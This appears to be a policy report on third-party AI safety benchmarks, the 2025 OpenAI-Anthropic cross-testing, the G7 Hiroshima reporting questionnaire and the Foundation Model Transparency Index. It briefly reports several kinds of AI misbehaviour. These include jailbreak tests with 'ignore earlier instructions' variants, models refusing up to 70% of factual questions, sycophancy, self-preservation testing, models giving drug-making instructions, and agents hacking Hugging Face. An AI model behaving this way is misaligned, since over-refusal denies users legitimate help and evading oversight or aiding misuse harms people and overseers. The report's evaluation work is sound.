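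An outside body can avoid this by choosing the questions, sending them to every model with the same settings, and using the same grader for all the answers. Four projects do this in somewhat different ways:

- HELM Safety, from Stanford University, combines five existing tests that cover subjects such as bias, harmful requests and excessive refusal.
- AIR-Bench has prompts for 314 kinds of risk, which its creators took from government rules and companies' own policies.
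- The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes a dashboard of leading models' results on safety tests alongside their results on tests of ability.
- AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, compares a model's rate of unsafe answers with that of a reference system and gives it one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent".

The reporting format affects what a reader learns. An average over five tests makes models easy to rank, but a model's average can improve while it gets worse on one test. Separate scores for a long list of risks show where a model is weak, but with only a few prompts for each risk, many of the differences will be due to chance. Grades hide small differences that may not matter, though they can make two models just either side of a grade boundary look further apart than they are.

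The virology test discussed earlier is also a shared test, because SecureBio runs it on different companies' models. On the version SecureBio recommends, OpenAI's o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%. The settings may not have been identical, but the results suggest the models have become steadily better at solving practical problems in a virology laboratory.

### When a test stops separating models

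OpenAI's own report showed no improvement on virology between o1 and o3, which both scored 59%. OpenAI used an early set of questions and asked the models to choose one correct answer, whereas the version SecureBio recommends requires them to identify every correct answer. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated, meaning that the models had reached a level where their scores no longer reflected differences in ability.

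The format of a multiple-choice question greatly affects how often a random guess is right. If a question has five options and one right answer, a random guess will be right 20% of the time. If one or more of the options could be right, there are 31 possible answers, and a random guess will be right about 3% of the time. The single-answer format therefore gives more credit for partial knowledge and leaves less room for a better model's extra knowledge to raise its score.

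Saturation can also hide differences between safeguards. Suppose one model gives harmful help in 0.1% of cases and another in 0.5%. On a test with 100 prompts, the first has a 90% chance of a perfect score and the second a 61% chance. Both will get perfect scores about 55% of the time, even though one fails five times as often. Testers can use harder prompts or many more of them, but then the new scores won't be comparable with the old ones.

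Developers can also train models to do well on a public test. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI systems to devise training methods that improved a model on several public safety benchmarks at once. The benchmarks measured ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users) and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, and the improvements generalised, so this kind of training can be worthwhile. But a benchmark is weaker evidence of safety once a developer has trained a model on it, and an outside body usually can't tell whether that has happened.

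### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, so the results describe the models more than the finished products.

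| What OpenAI tested | Main result |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Following the developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models scored below o3 and o4-mini, partly because of grading errors |
| Answering factual questions without web search | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 gave more correct answers and more false ones |
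| Avoiding rule-breaking and lies in 13 simulated tasks | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall |

The jailbreak test had 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations, such as a translation or a request to ignore earlier instructions. A grading model scored how harmful each answer was, and the main metric counted only the most harmful tenth. OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the apparent failures and concluded that the grader's mistakes caused most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models.

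In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to discriminate against families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused outright, which the grader marked as a success. Opus 4 listed lawful ways to choose tenants and advised the landlord to treat everyone equally, which the grader marked as a failure. The grader made mistakes with every model, but more often with the Claude models. One likely reason is that it recognised blunt refusals better than answers that redirected the user.

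Such mistakes lower a model's score more when only the worst answers count. Suppose a model faces 1,200 attempts and gives 20 harmful answers, and the grader wrongly marks another 40 as completely harmful. If every answer counts, the model's score falls from 98.3% to 95%. If only the worst 120 count, it falls from 83% to 50%. The metric is useful because attackers look for a model's weakest point, but people need to check the answers it counts.

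OpenAI also warned that some of its tests weren't neutral. In the test of conflicting instructions, people had searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models fail, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude. Suppose two models each fall for 100 tricks, and none of the tricks works on both. If testers build a test from 50 tricks that work on the first model, that model will fail every time and the second will get a perfect score, although both are equally easy to trick. OpenAI had developed most of its 13 simulated tasks against its own smaller reasoning models, so those tasks may have the same problem.

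On the factual questions, which model is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. On one set of short questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, but Claude answered far fewer. If two models were each right half the time when they answered, one that answered 30 of 100 questions would give 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and one that answered all 100 would give 50 of each. Someone who can easily check the answers might prefer the second model, while a patient asking about a drug might be better off with the first. With web search on, all the models did so well that the test became almost trivial.

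Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic tested for different behaviour, namely sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, as well as abilities that could undermine safety tests and oversight. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model except o3. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Because these tests used simulated situations, they can show that a model is capable of bad behaviour, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

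The exchange was most useful for finding problems with the tests. OpenAI's grader made mistakes when scoring another company's style of refusal, and OpenAI's researchers published examples. OpenAI also said that Anthropic's less conventional scenarios gave it more confidence that its models behaved well outside its usual tests. But each company chose its own tests and wrote up its own results, and OpenAI said it wasn't aiming for exact comparisons, so the results are a weak basis for ranking the two companies.

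It is hard to show that the exchange changed either company's models. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5 on sycophancy, false statements and misuse, all areas the exchange had covered. However, it had released GPT-5 before publishing the results, and it said that Anthropic's findings broadly matched its existing research priorities. This suggests the exchange mostly confirmed work already under way.

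OpenAI and Anthropic both called the exchange a pilot, but there is no clear public evidence of a second round. Anthropic later released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models (listed on its *Alignment Science Blog*). Outsiders can use it without waiting for two rivals to agree. OpenAI found the exchange fairly easy to run but thought more standard software would help, and suggested that independent bodies such as the US and UK government institutes could be especially useful here.

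### Public and private questions

Anyone who runs a shared test has to decide whether to publish the questions. If the questions are public, other researchers can repeat the test, find mistakes in the answers and debate whether it measures anything important. But developers can also train on them, deliberately or by accident, and questions on subjects such as biological weapons may be dangerous to publish.

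Private test questions are harder to train on, but readers have to trust that the questions are relevant, that the official answers are right, and that the tester treated every company equally. Questions are also difficult to keep private. If a tester sends them to a model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to record them. The Frontier Model Forum has suggested that evaluators might share private test sets with other developers, which would save work but would also give the questions to companies whose models they are meant to test.

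AILuminate has public prompts for practice and hidden prompts for official grades, so testers can compare a model's results on the two sets. Testers who keep all their questions private can still publish the number of questions, the results of a check on the grader, and one example with the dangerous details removed.

They could also replace some of the questions each year and publish the ones they removed. Outsiders could then check how developers got their earlier scores, and developers would gain nothing on the next test by memorising the published questions. But the check would come late, perhaps a year after companies released the models, and some questions about biological weapons would still be too dangerous to publish.

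## What companies told the G7 in a common questionnaire

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework is the main international questionnaire on how companies manage AI risks. The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs it. By 30 November 2026, the OECD's register listed 60 reports from 44 organisations, including several leading developers.

### How the questionnaire works

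G7 leaders started the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process at their May 2023 summit. That December, G7 ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct, which encourages developers of advanced AI to take 11 actions, such as reducing risks and reporting publicly. In March 2024 the G7 promised to develop a way to monitor how companies applied the code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire, and 20 organisations from ten countries tried it that summer, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The final version opened in February 2025.

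The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections. Companies answer all but one in their own words.

| Section | Questions | Example of what a company must describe |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | How it tests whether a model is ready to leave development |
| Managing risks and information security | 8 | How test results affect what it does about a risk |
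| Public reporting on AI systems | 5 | Which safety results it publishes elsewhere |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | How it trains staff in its risk policies |
| Identifying AI-generated content | 2 | How users can tell that they are dealing with an AI |
| Research on safety and social risks | 4 | What it does to reduce environmental risks |
| Benefits to society | 4 | How it helps people understand AI |

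One question covers whether the company uses metrics to evaluate risk, and with what caveats. No question covers the results, so a company can complete the form without reporting a result for any safety metric.

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can take part if it comes from a member country of the OECD or the related Global Partnership on AI, or from another country that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. In January 2026 these rules still excluded organisations from 13 countries whose governments publicly supported the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

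The OECD publishes the answers without verifying them. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check only that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The organisation has to attest that its answers are accurate, and the OECD can remove it from the list of participants if they turn out to be false. The OECD would probably need to hear about a false answer from a journalist, a regulator or someone inside the company.

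### The first round

The OECD published the first 19 reports in early May 2025 and had published 24 by late November. Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese and seven were American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. Microsoft and a preparatory school in South Korea both answered the same 39 questions.

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 reports. The OECD (2025) announced that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail. Because the reports are a single round of unverified answers, they can show which methods companies say they use, but not whether those methods were improving. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that the reports varied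 widely, partly because the form had so little structure.

Bogen and colleagues examined the first round more critically in a January 2026 study published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They read all 24 reports and interviewed people from companies and civil society groups, and some who had helped design the framework. They collected 110 survey responses through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. Researchers were the largest group of respondents, so the survey is a poor guide to what AI companies think. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The study is still quite critical of what companies wrote.

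The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight wrote as developers and six as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use). The rest took mixed or other approaches. Two companies that treat their most powerful models in the same way may still give different answers if one describes how it tests that model and the other describes its policy for every product.

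Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Most also did not clearly distinguish what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. For example, a sentence about reviewing high-risk systems before release might describe a rule that has applied to every product for years, or a trial in one department.

Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which companies could answer by saying they had a policy. On privacy, for example, companies tended to mention their policies without explaining how they removed personal details from training data.

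The companies best able to give detailed answers sometimes gave less detail than others. Some developers of large general-purpose models relied on links to their own system cards and policies. About a third of all the reports used links extensively, and some organisations gave links instead of answering.

### Two companies' answers

OpenAI and Anthropic both filed on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mostly contains prose answers, while Anthropic's report of the same title (2025) mostly refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub, a group of pages on its website.

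| Question | OpenAI's answer | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| How do you test whether a model is fit to leave development? | Staff, outside experts and automated systems try to provoke failures; more than 100 outsiders tested GPT-4o before launch | See the hub's section on risk assessments |
| Do you use incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to identify risks? | Yes | Yes |
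| Do you use risk metrics, and with what caveats? | Yes, such as how often outputs are flagged; some risks are hard to quantify, and scores may need rechecking as systems change | See the hub's sections on identifying and assessing risks |

Both companies say yes when asked about incident reports, but neither says in its report how many incidents it looked at or what it changed afterwards. A reader therefore can't compare their answers any further.

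OpenAI's first answer is more informative. The outside testers of GPT-4o spoke 45 languages between them and had access to versions of the model for several months before launch. These details measure effort, but the answer doesn't include how many serious problems the testers found or how many OpenAI fixed, although it links to a system card with more detail. To compare the two companies' testing, a reader would still have to find the same information about one of Anthropic's models, which the questionnaire was supposed to make unnecessary.

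Thirty-three of Anthropic's 39 answers do little more than direct the reader to other pages. Its report is 10 pages, while OpenAI's is 30 and Microsoft's is 60. These lengths are a bad measure of openness, because Anthropic publishes a great deal elsewhere, including in its system cards.

Links also make it hard to tell what a company was reporting on a given date. The hub's page on risk assessment, *Voluntary Commitments*, now describes how Anthropic complies with California's reporting law. The legislature passed that law five months after Anthropic filed its report, so someone who follows the 2025 report's links will read text from a later date. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies put their answers in the report itself, even if they have to copy them from other documents.

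Even a direct answer may reveal little about how well a process works. In 2025 OpenAI reported that it evaluated advanced agents in real time, using monitoring systems that would "track and enforce safe behavior". Readers couldn't tell from this answer which agents the systems covered or how often they missed unsafe behavior. The 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents doesn't show that the answer was false, since OpenAI may well have had such systems.

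### What participants say they gained

*Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency* summarises interviews that University of Tokyo researchers held with 11 of the first 19 participants, mostly Japanese companies, along with four American ones. The companies had different readers in mind, including governments, business customers, the public and their own staff. Some wanted to show they were ready for future regulation, and others wanted to reassure clients about who was responsible for which risks.

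Many of the companies said that preparing the report was as valuable as publishing it, because departments had to coordinate, agree on terms and clarify who did what. Bogen and colleagues similarly found that reporting could help organisations clarify responsibilities and find gaps in their policies. This is the best evidence that the questionnaire affected companies internally, and clearer responsibilities could help a company deal with a dangerous test result. But neither account describes a company adding a test or delaying a release because of the report.

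Bogen and colleagues asked survey participants whether completing the framework had helped change their organisation's policies, with "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the options. The published findings don't include how many chose each answer. Even a full count would cover few organisations, because only 24 had filed a report.

The positive accounts all come from organisations that chose to take part, so a company that saw no point in reporting would be missing from them. The two groups of researchers also drew on many of the same participants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had studied different companies. Of the seventeen organisations that had joined a task force to help develop the framework, fewer than half filed a report. Those that didn't knew the questionnaire well, so many of them probably didn't expect the benefits to justify the work.

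### Flexibility and ranking

The open questions made it easier for very different organisations to take part. A bank that uses someone else's model didn't choose the training data, so a strict form might force it to leave many answers blank. The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2025) defends this flexibility and values honest, timely disclosure over complete answers.

But flexibility makes the reports less useful for choosing between companies, so reporting does less for a careful company's reputation. Flexibility can also discourage companies from taking part, because their staff have to work out what to include and how much detail to give. This is harder for small companies, which often have no AI policy specialist.

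At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, the researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports, and several participants strongly objected. They worried that simple rankings would distort incentives, discourage companies from taking part and encourage them to focus on looking good. The objection has some force, even though companies with weak practices would benefit from having no ranking. Scoring unverified prose could reward the company with the best writers, and a company that admitted to a gap in its testing might score lower than one that had the same gap but didn't mention it.

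A less risky approach would be to let readers filter the reports by question, company size and type of business, as Bogen and colleagues suggest. A hospital could then compare several developers' answers about incidents and judge them for itself. Bogen and colleagues also want companies to disclose which parts of a report an outsider has audited, which would give readers a reason to trust those parts more.

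### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a new version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) said it wanted to attract more small and medium-sized companies. The new version keeps the seven sections but replaces much of the free text with lists of options.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered questions | 39 | 31, many with several parts |
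| Answers | Almost all free text | Tick-boxes and free text |
| Organisation's role | Not a separate question | Model developer, application developer or deployer, with recommended questions for each |
| Severe risks | An example within a general question | A separate question on how the organisation sets danger thresholds |
| AI agents | No separate question | A question on controls such as human approval and activity logs |
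| Test scores | Not required | Not required |

Some of the changes in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* address weaknesses in the earlier version. The framework asks organisations to describe who can approve the deployment of a model, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place. Companies can answer the question about agents with "not currently implemented", which makes it harder to present a plan as current practice.

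Tick-boxes make answers easier to count, but they can hide large differences. For example, "independent third-party red teaming" means that outsiders attack the model to find its weaknesses. A company that gave two people access for three days could tick that box, and so could one that gave a team of ten access for a month. An optional text box can show the difference only if both companies fill it in with similar details.

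Companies can name the metrics they use, but the form still has no question about the results. Microsoft, which worked with the task force that developed version 2.0, has called consistent measurement a major gap in the industry, according to IT Brief Australia. The new version leaves most of that gap open. It includes an optional question about the staff time and money that organisations spend on compliance. If enough of them answer, researchers could estimate how much the burden of reporting deters small companies.

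### Who reported in 2026

The OECD's register listed 35 reports for 2026 by 30 November, compared with 25 for all of 2025. Nineteen came from organisations that hadn't reported before. Ten of these newcomers were French, although no French organisation had reported in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and the OECD launched the new version in Paris, so government promotion probably contributed more to the growth than customer demand did.

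Most of the newcomers aren't frontier developers. They include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelance workers. Their reports may be useful to their customers but contain little about how the most powerful models are tested. Cohere is the best-known model developer among the newcomers.

When it launched version 2.0, the OECD (2026) published a list of 56 organisations that had pledged to complete the new form. Six months later, 21 of them (about 38%) had a 2026 report in the register. Both figures count Google, which appears to have pledged and reported. The pledges had no binding deadline, so the other 35 hadn't necessarily broken theirs. But the OECD had encouraged organisations to report by 1 September if they wanted to be in its next analysis, and most of those listed missed that date. Another 14 reports came from organisations that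 weren't on the list, including Anthropic.

| Developer | 2025 report | Pledge in May 2026 | 2026 report by 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |

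Amazon had filed its first report at the end of October 2025, so it was only about a month late with the next one. Meta and xAI had never filed, and neither had any Chinese developer. The questionnaire therefore can't show whether companies that don't file are less careful than those that do.

Twenty organisations had reported by the end of May 2025, and 14 of them reported again in 2026. The other six had not reported again 18 months or more after their first report, although the parent company of one, TELUS Digital, had. AI21 Labs was another of the six, despite its high score in the 2025 transparency index. The OECD's rules from the pilot of version 2.0 allow it to remove participants that don't report for more than a year, but the old reports were still in the register.

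### Comparing a company's reports over time

It should be easier to see whether a company's practices have changed when it has reported twice, as OpenAI did in 2025 and 2026. The change of form makes such comparisons harder, though, since a company may add a detail only because the new form has a box for it.

In 2025 OpenAI described two programmes that encourage people to find security problems, one offering rewards for reporting them and the other offering research grants. The new form lists seven kinds of incentive, including public recognition and early access to products. If a company that first reported two incentives now ticks four, it may have started two new programmes or left two old ones out of its first report. It will also be hard to tell new measures from newly reported ones in the answers about agents, since many companies will be describing those controls in this form for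 the first time.

Bogen and colleagues recommend keeping a stable core of questions and adding others as the technology changes. They also want companies to explain how their governance has changed over time, whether because of the framework or for other reasons. Version 2.0 has no question about this. A useful answer would give the date of a change, the reason for it and evidence an outsider could check, such as a release the company delayed because of a new testing step.

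## Whether public scoring makes companies disclose more

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running public scoring of AI developers, with editions in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Companies disclosed a lot of new information when the researchers asked for it in 2024, but several large developers disclosed less about their newer models in 2025. The average score doesn't reliably show these changes, because the researchers also changed the questions and which companies they scored.

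### How a company earns points

The index covers foundation models, general-purpose models that people can adapt to many uses. Researchers at Stanford and other universities wanted the index to encourage disclosure and to show whether developers became more open over time. They said in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that they would adjust the indicators as the technology changed.

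There are 100 indicators, each worth one point. In 2025, 34 covered what goes into building a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 covered the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 covered what happens after release, such as how the company enforces its rules for users.

Two researchers separately decide whether a company's disclosure earns each point, then discuss any disagreements. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions. There are no half points, and in the first two editions the researchers usually awarded the point in borderline cases.

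Companies see their draft scores and can respond before publication. In 2025 they clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised the average score by 9.7 points, according to Wan and colleagues. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points. A final score therefore partly reflects how much work a company put into answering. IBM, which scored 95, copied the format of the researchers' sample answers in almost all of its own. The Stanford centre that runs the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, though the researchers say these did not affect the scores.

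### What asking achieved in 2024

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average company score rose from 37 in the index's first edition to 58 in its second. For the first edition, the researchers searched public documents about ten companies. For the second, they asked 19 companies to report on all 100 indicators, and 14 agreed.

On average, companies disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to their scores. Without these disclosures, the average score would have been about 44. The other seven points of the increase could have come from changes in which companies were scored, newer models, or public information that the researchers had missed in 2023.

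AI21 Labs is the clearest case of a company responding to the request. Its score rose from 25 to 75. The researchers assessed the same model, Jurassic-2, both times, so the increase didn't come from switching to a more open model. The company published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process. The researchers also assessed OpenAI on the same model as before, and it gained one point for explaining that it had withdrawn an inaccurate tool for detecting AI-written text.

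It is less clear that being graded in 2023 made companies more open. Companies first scored in 2024 averaged 57.5, only about a point less than those scored before. We would expect a bigger difference if a poor grade had pushed companies to improve. Bommasani and colleagues compare new and returning companies partly because of earlier audits of face recognition systems. Three systems criticised for unequal accuracy across demographic groups had become much fairer a year later, while two newly audited systems still had large gaps in accuracy.

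The index's comparison of new and returning companies is imperfect, because the new ones could also have learned from the first edition. Three of the six new companies had also released their model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), compared with three of the eight returning companies, and companies that release weights tend to score higher. Still, the 2024 results are better evidence that detailed requests increase disclosure than that public grades do. Some developers also said they took part because customers had asked about transparency.

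Most of the biggest increases were on subjects other than safety testing, such as computing power, usage policies and the people who prepare training data. Of the eight companies scored in both years, six improved on the indicators about risks, but only AI21 Labs improved on those about safeguards.

### Why the average fell in 2025

The average fell to 40.7 in 2025. Much of this drop came from the change in companies. The five that left the index had averaged 62.6 in 2024, while the four that joined, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. Comparing the same companies in both years gives a very different result:

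| Companies | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in each edition | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine companies scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven of these that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| The same seven without IBM and Writer | 54.4 | 42.4 | −12.0 |

The fall of 17 points greatly overstates how much the typical company changed, but the fall of two points obscures differences between companies. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other five companies that wrote their own reports all scored lower than before.

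In 2025, the researchers compiled the reports for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own in 2024. The compiled reports averaged 25 points, while the reports that companies wrote themselves averaged 54. Some of this gap comes from who wrote the report, because a company can include information that outsiders could not have found.

Some of the gap is probably real, though. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something public, such as a change log, which the researchers could find themselves. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of the six points. The others averaged 3.5, which is about a quarter lower, compared with more than half lower on the whole index.

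The questions also changed. The researchers kept only nine indicators the same, added 55 new ones, and made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging older ones. Many became stricter. A company could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. It also had to publish the code and prompts to get credit for a test that outsiders can repeat.

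Other indicators became easier. A company now had to name only its five largest sources of each kind of training data, and it could earn some points by saying which supplier had the information. Stricter scoring probably lowered the average overall, but the published scores don't show by how much.

### What companies stopped disclosing

The unchanged indicators provide better evidence of a real decline, because companies gave less informative answers to the same questions. Wan and colleagues give several examples:

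| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 1.2 trillion tokens of training data | No figure |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure supplied the computing power | No supplier |
| Meta | 16,000 chips of a named type | The type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number of chips |
| Amazon | How it tells customers about new versions and gives them time to switch | No public policy on versions for its newer models |

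These companies disclosed less about their new models than about earlier ones. They didn't delete the earlier information, but the public still knows less about the models in current use.

Some of the information that companies dropped was more relevant to safety. Meta had listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it considered for Llama 2, including help with crime and unqualified medical advice, but it published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI explained in its GPT-4 system card how staff and automated systems caught people who broke its rules and when it suspended them. The o3 system card had much less on enforcement.

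A company can also disclose less precise information without losing a point. AI21 Labs gave exact numbers for two types of chip in 2024, but in 2025 it gave only a total of about 1,500 chips and an approximate split between two manufacturers.

Mistral's 37-point fall is harder to interpret. In 2024 the company chose to be assessed on Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download. In 2025 it sent no report, and the researchers assessed Medium 3, a closed model. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that companies could raise their scores by choosing their most transparent model. The drop may therefore reflect both a real move towards secrecy and a change in who chose the model and wrote the report.

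Six companies have scores for all three years:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −23 |
| Average | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 | +7.2 |

(One passage in the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but the scores of 46 and 31 are the ones that fit its overall average.)

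All six companies' scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. On average they were still seven points above their 2023 level, even with stricter questions, so some of the gains may have lasted. But Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in this group to the bottom two. If the questions had become equally harder for every company, all the scores would have dropped but the ranking would have stayed the same. The new questions may have suited some companies better than others, but the examples from Meta and OpenAI suggest that at least part of their decline was real.

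The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company said its staff were too busy to take part, and another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a business that sells to other businesses.

Refusing to send a report can also protect a company from a bad grade. The researchers scored six companies that sent no report, but they left out others, including Microsoft, which had taken part in 2024. A company that expects to be left out if it sends no report has less reason to prepare one. Scoring all the major developers, whether or not they cooperate, would remove this advantage.

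### Why large developers score in the middle

The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index scored between 31 and 46. They ranked fourth through seventh and ninth out of 13.

Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers avoid low ranks but gain little from high ones. Companies with those incentives should drift towards the middle, and these five companies' scores fit that pattern. In 2023 they ranged from 12 (Amazon) to 54 (Meta), a spread of 42 points. By 2025 the spread was 15 points, because Amazon had improved and Meta had declined.

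But the five companies could have ended up there without considering the ranking at all. They are large and can afford staff to write detailed usage and privacy policies, which earn points. They also compete to build the most capable models, so they have more to lose by revealing their methods. Consistent with this, the five scored considerably worse than the other companies on disclosing how they build their models, and slightly better on disclosing what happens after release.

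Companies also cited commercial secrecy. Google would not disclose how much computing power it used for training, saying the figure could help competitors work out its approach. Anthropic described the missing information on 27 indicators as proprietary. Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to withhold information about their training data.

Coordination through the Forum seems less likely, and Wan and colleagues know of no evidence for it. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, which could reflect similar businesses or one company copying the other. Meta matched each of the other four members on fewer than 70. If the Forum had agreed on a common approach to disclosure, Meta's answers would probably look more like the other members'.

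The draft scores could help separate these explanations. If companies mainly want to avoid the bottom of the ranking, those with low draft scores should add the most information and stop once they reach the middle. AI21 Labs doesn't fit this pattern well, because its score rose more than any other company's between draft and final, and it finished third.

### What companies disclose about their tests

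Companies readily publish the results of tests that show what their models can do. They publish much less about risks, and very little that would let outsiders check either kind of result. Wan and colleagues found the following among the 13 companies:

| What the company disclosed | Number of companies |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
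| Overlap between training data and the capability tests | 0 |
| Results of risk tests done before release, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Outside parties hired to assess risks | 5 |
| How well safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |

This is a problem for shared safety reporting because readers need the details of a test to compare results. Nine of the 13 companies also didn't earn the point for publishing risk results at release, so the usual complaint that companies publish scores without their methods understates the problem for safety.

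Companies have reason to prefer publishing capability results, which help sell the model, over risk results, which might be used against them in court. They also tend to describe risks more often than they measure them. In 2024, 12 of 14 companies described their model's risks, but only five earned the point for testing unintended harms and four for testing deliberate misuse.

A disclosed result can still be hard to use. IBM reported safety scores between 0.81 and 0.87 for seven kinds of harm, with the lowest score for leaking personal information. Readers can't tell from the scores alone whether 0.81 is good enough for a hospital. IBM also labelled the scores as results for Granite 3.0, while the index lists Granite 3.3 as the model it assessed.

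Companies made more progress in disclosing how they protect models from theft. An earlier review of companies' White House pledges found that 11 of 16 signatories had published nothing about their security measures by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed enough to earn the point. The two groups aren't the same, but Wan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to disclosures companies made during scoring. This is some of the best evidence that the index has increased disclosure about safety as well as about training data and computing power.

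Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks. It also found that transparency declined in 2025 after improving in 2024. The decline matches the transparency index's results, but the report probably relies on that index, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### A second measure

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by technology companies, assesses what 13 developers publish about the effects of their models after release. Nine of them are also in the 2025 transparency index. The others include Microsoft and Cohere, which declined to take part in the index. The assessment covers 19 activities and draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

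Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) groups these activities into four practices and rates progress since 2025:

| Practice | Leading companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about how people use models | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Supporting and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and rule-breaking | Moderate | Limited |
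| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The usage rating for other companies is "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another. These ratings are too broad to show how much more a company disclosed.

Both measures show that disclosure about use is uneven. In the transparency index, companies earned on average only 25% of the points for usage data, but Anthropic, which had published an analysis of a million conversations, earned 60%. The index fell in 2025, while Partnership on AI found progress. These results are compatible because Partnership on AI looked at a later period and a narrower set of subjects, and rated change over a year instead of the level of disclosure.

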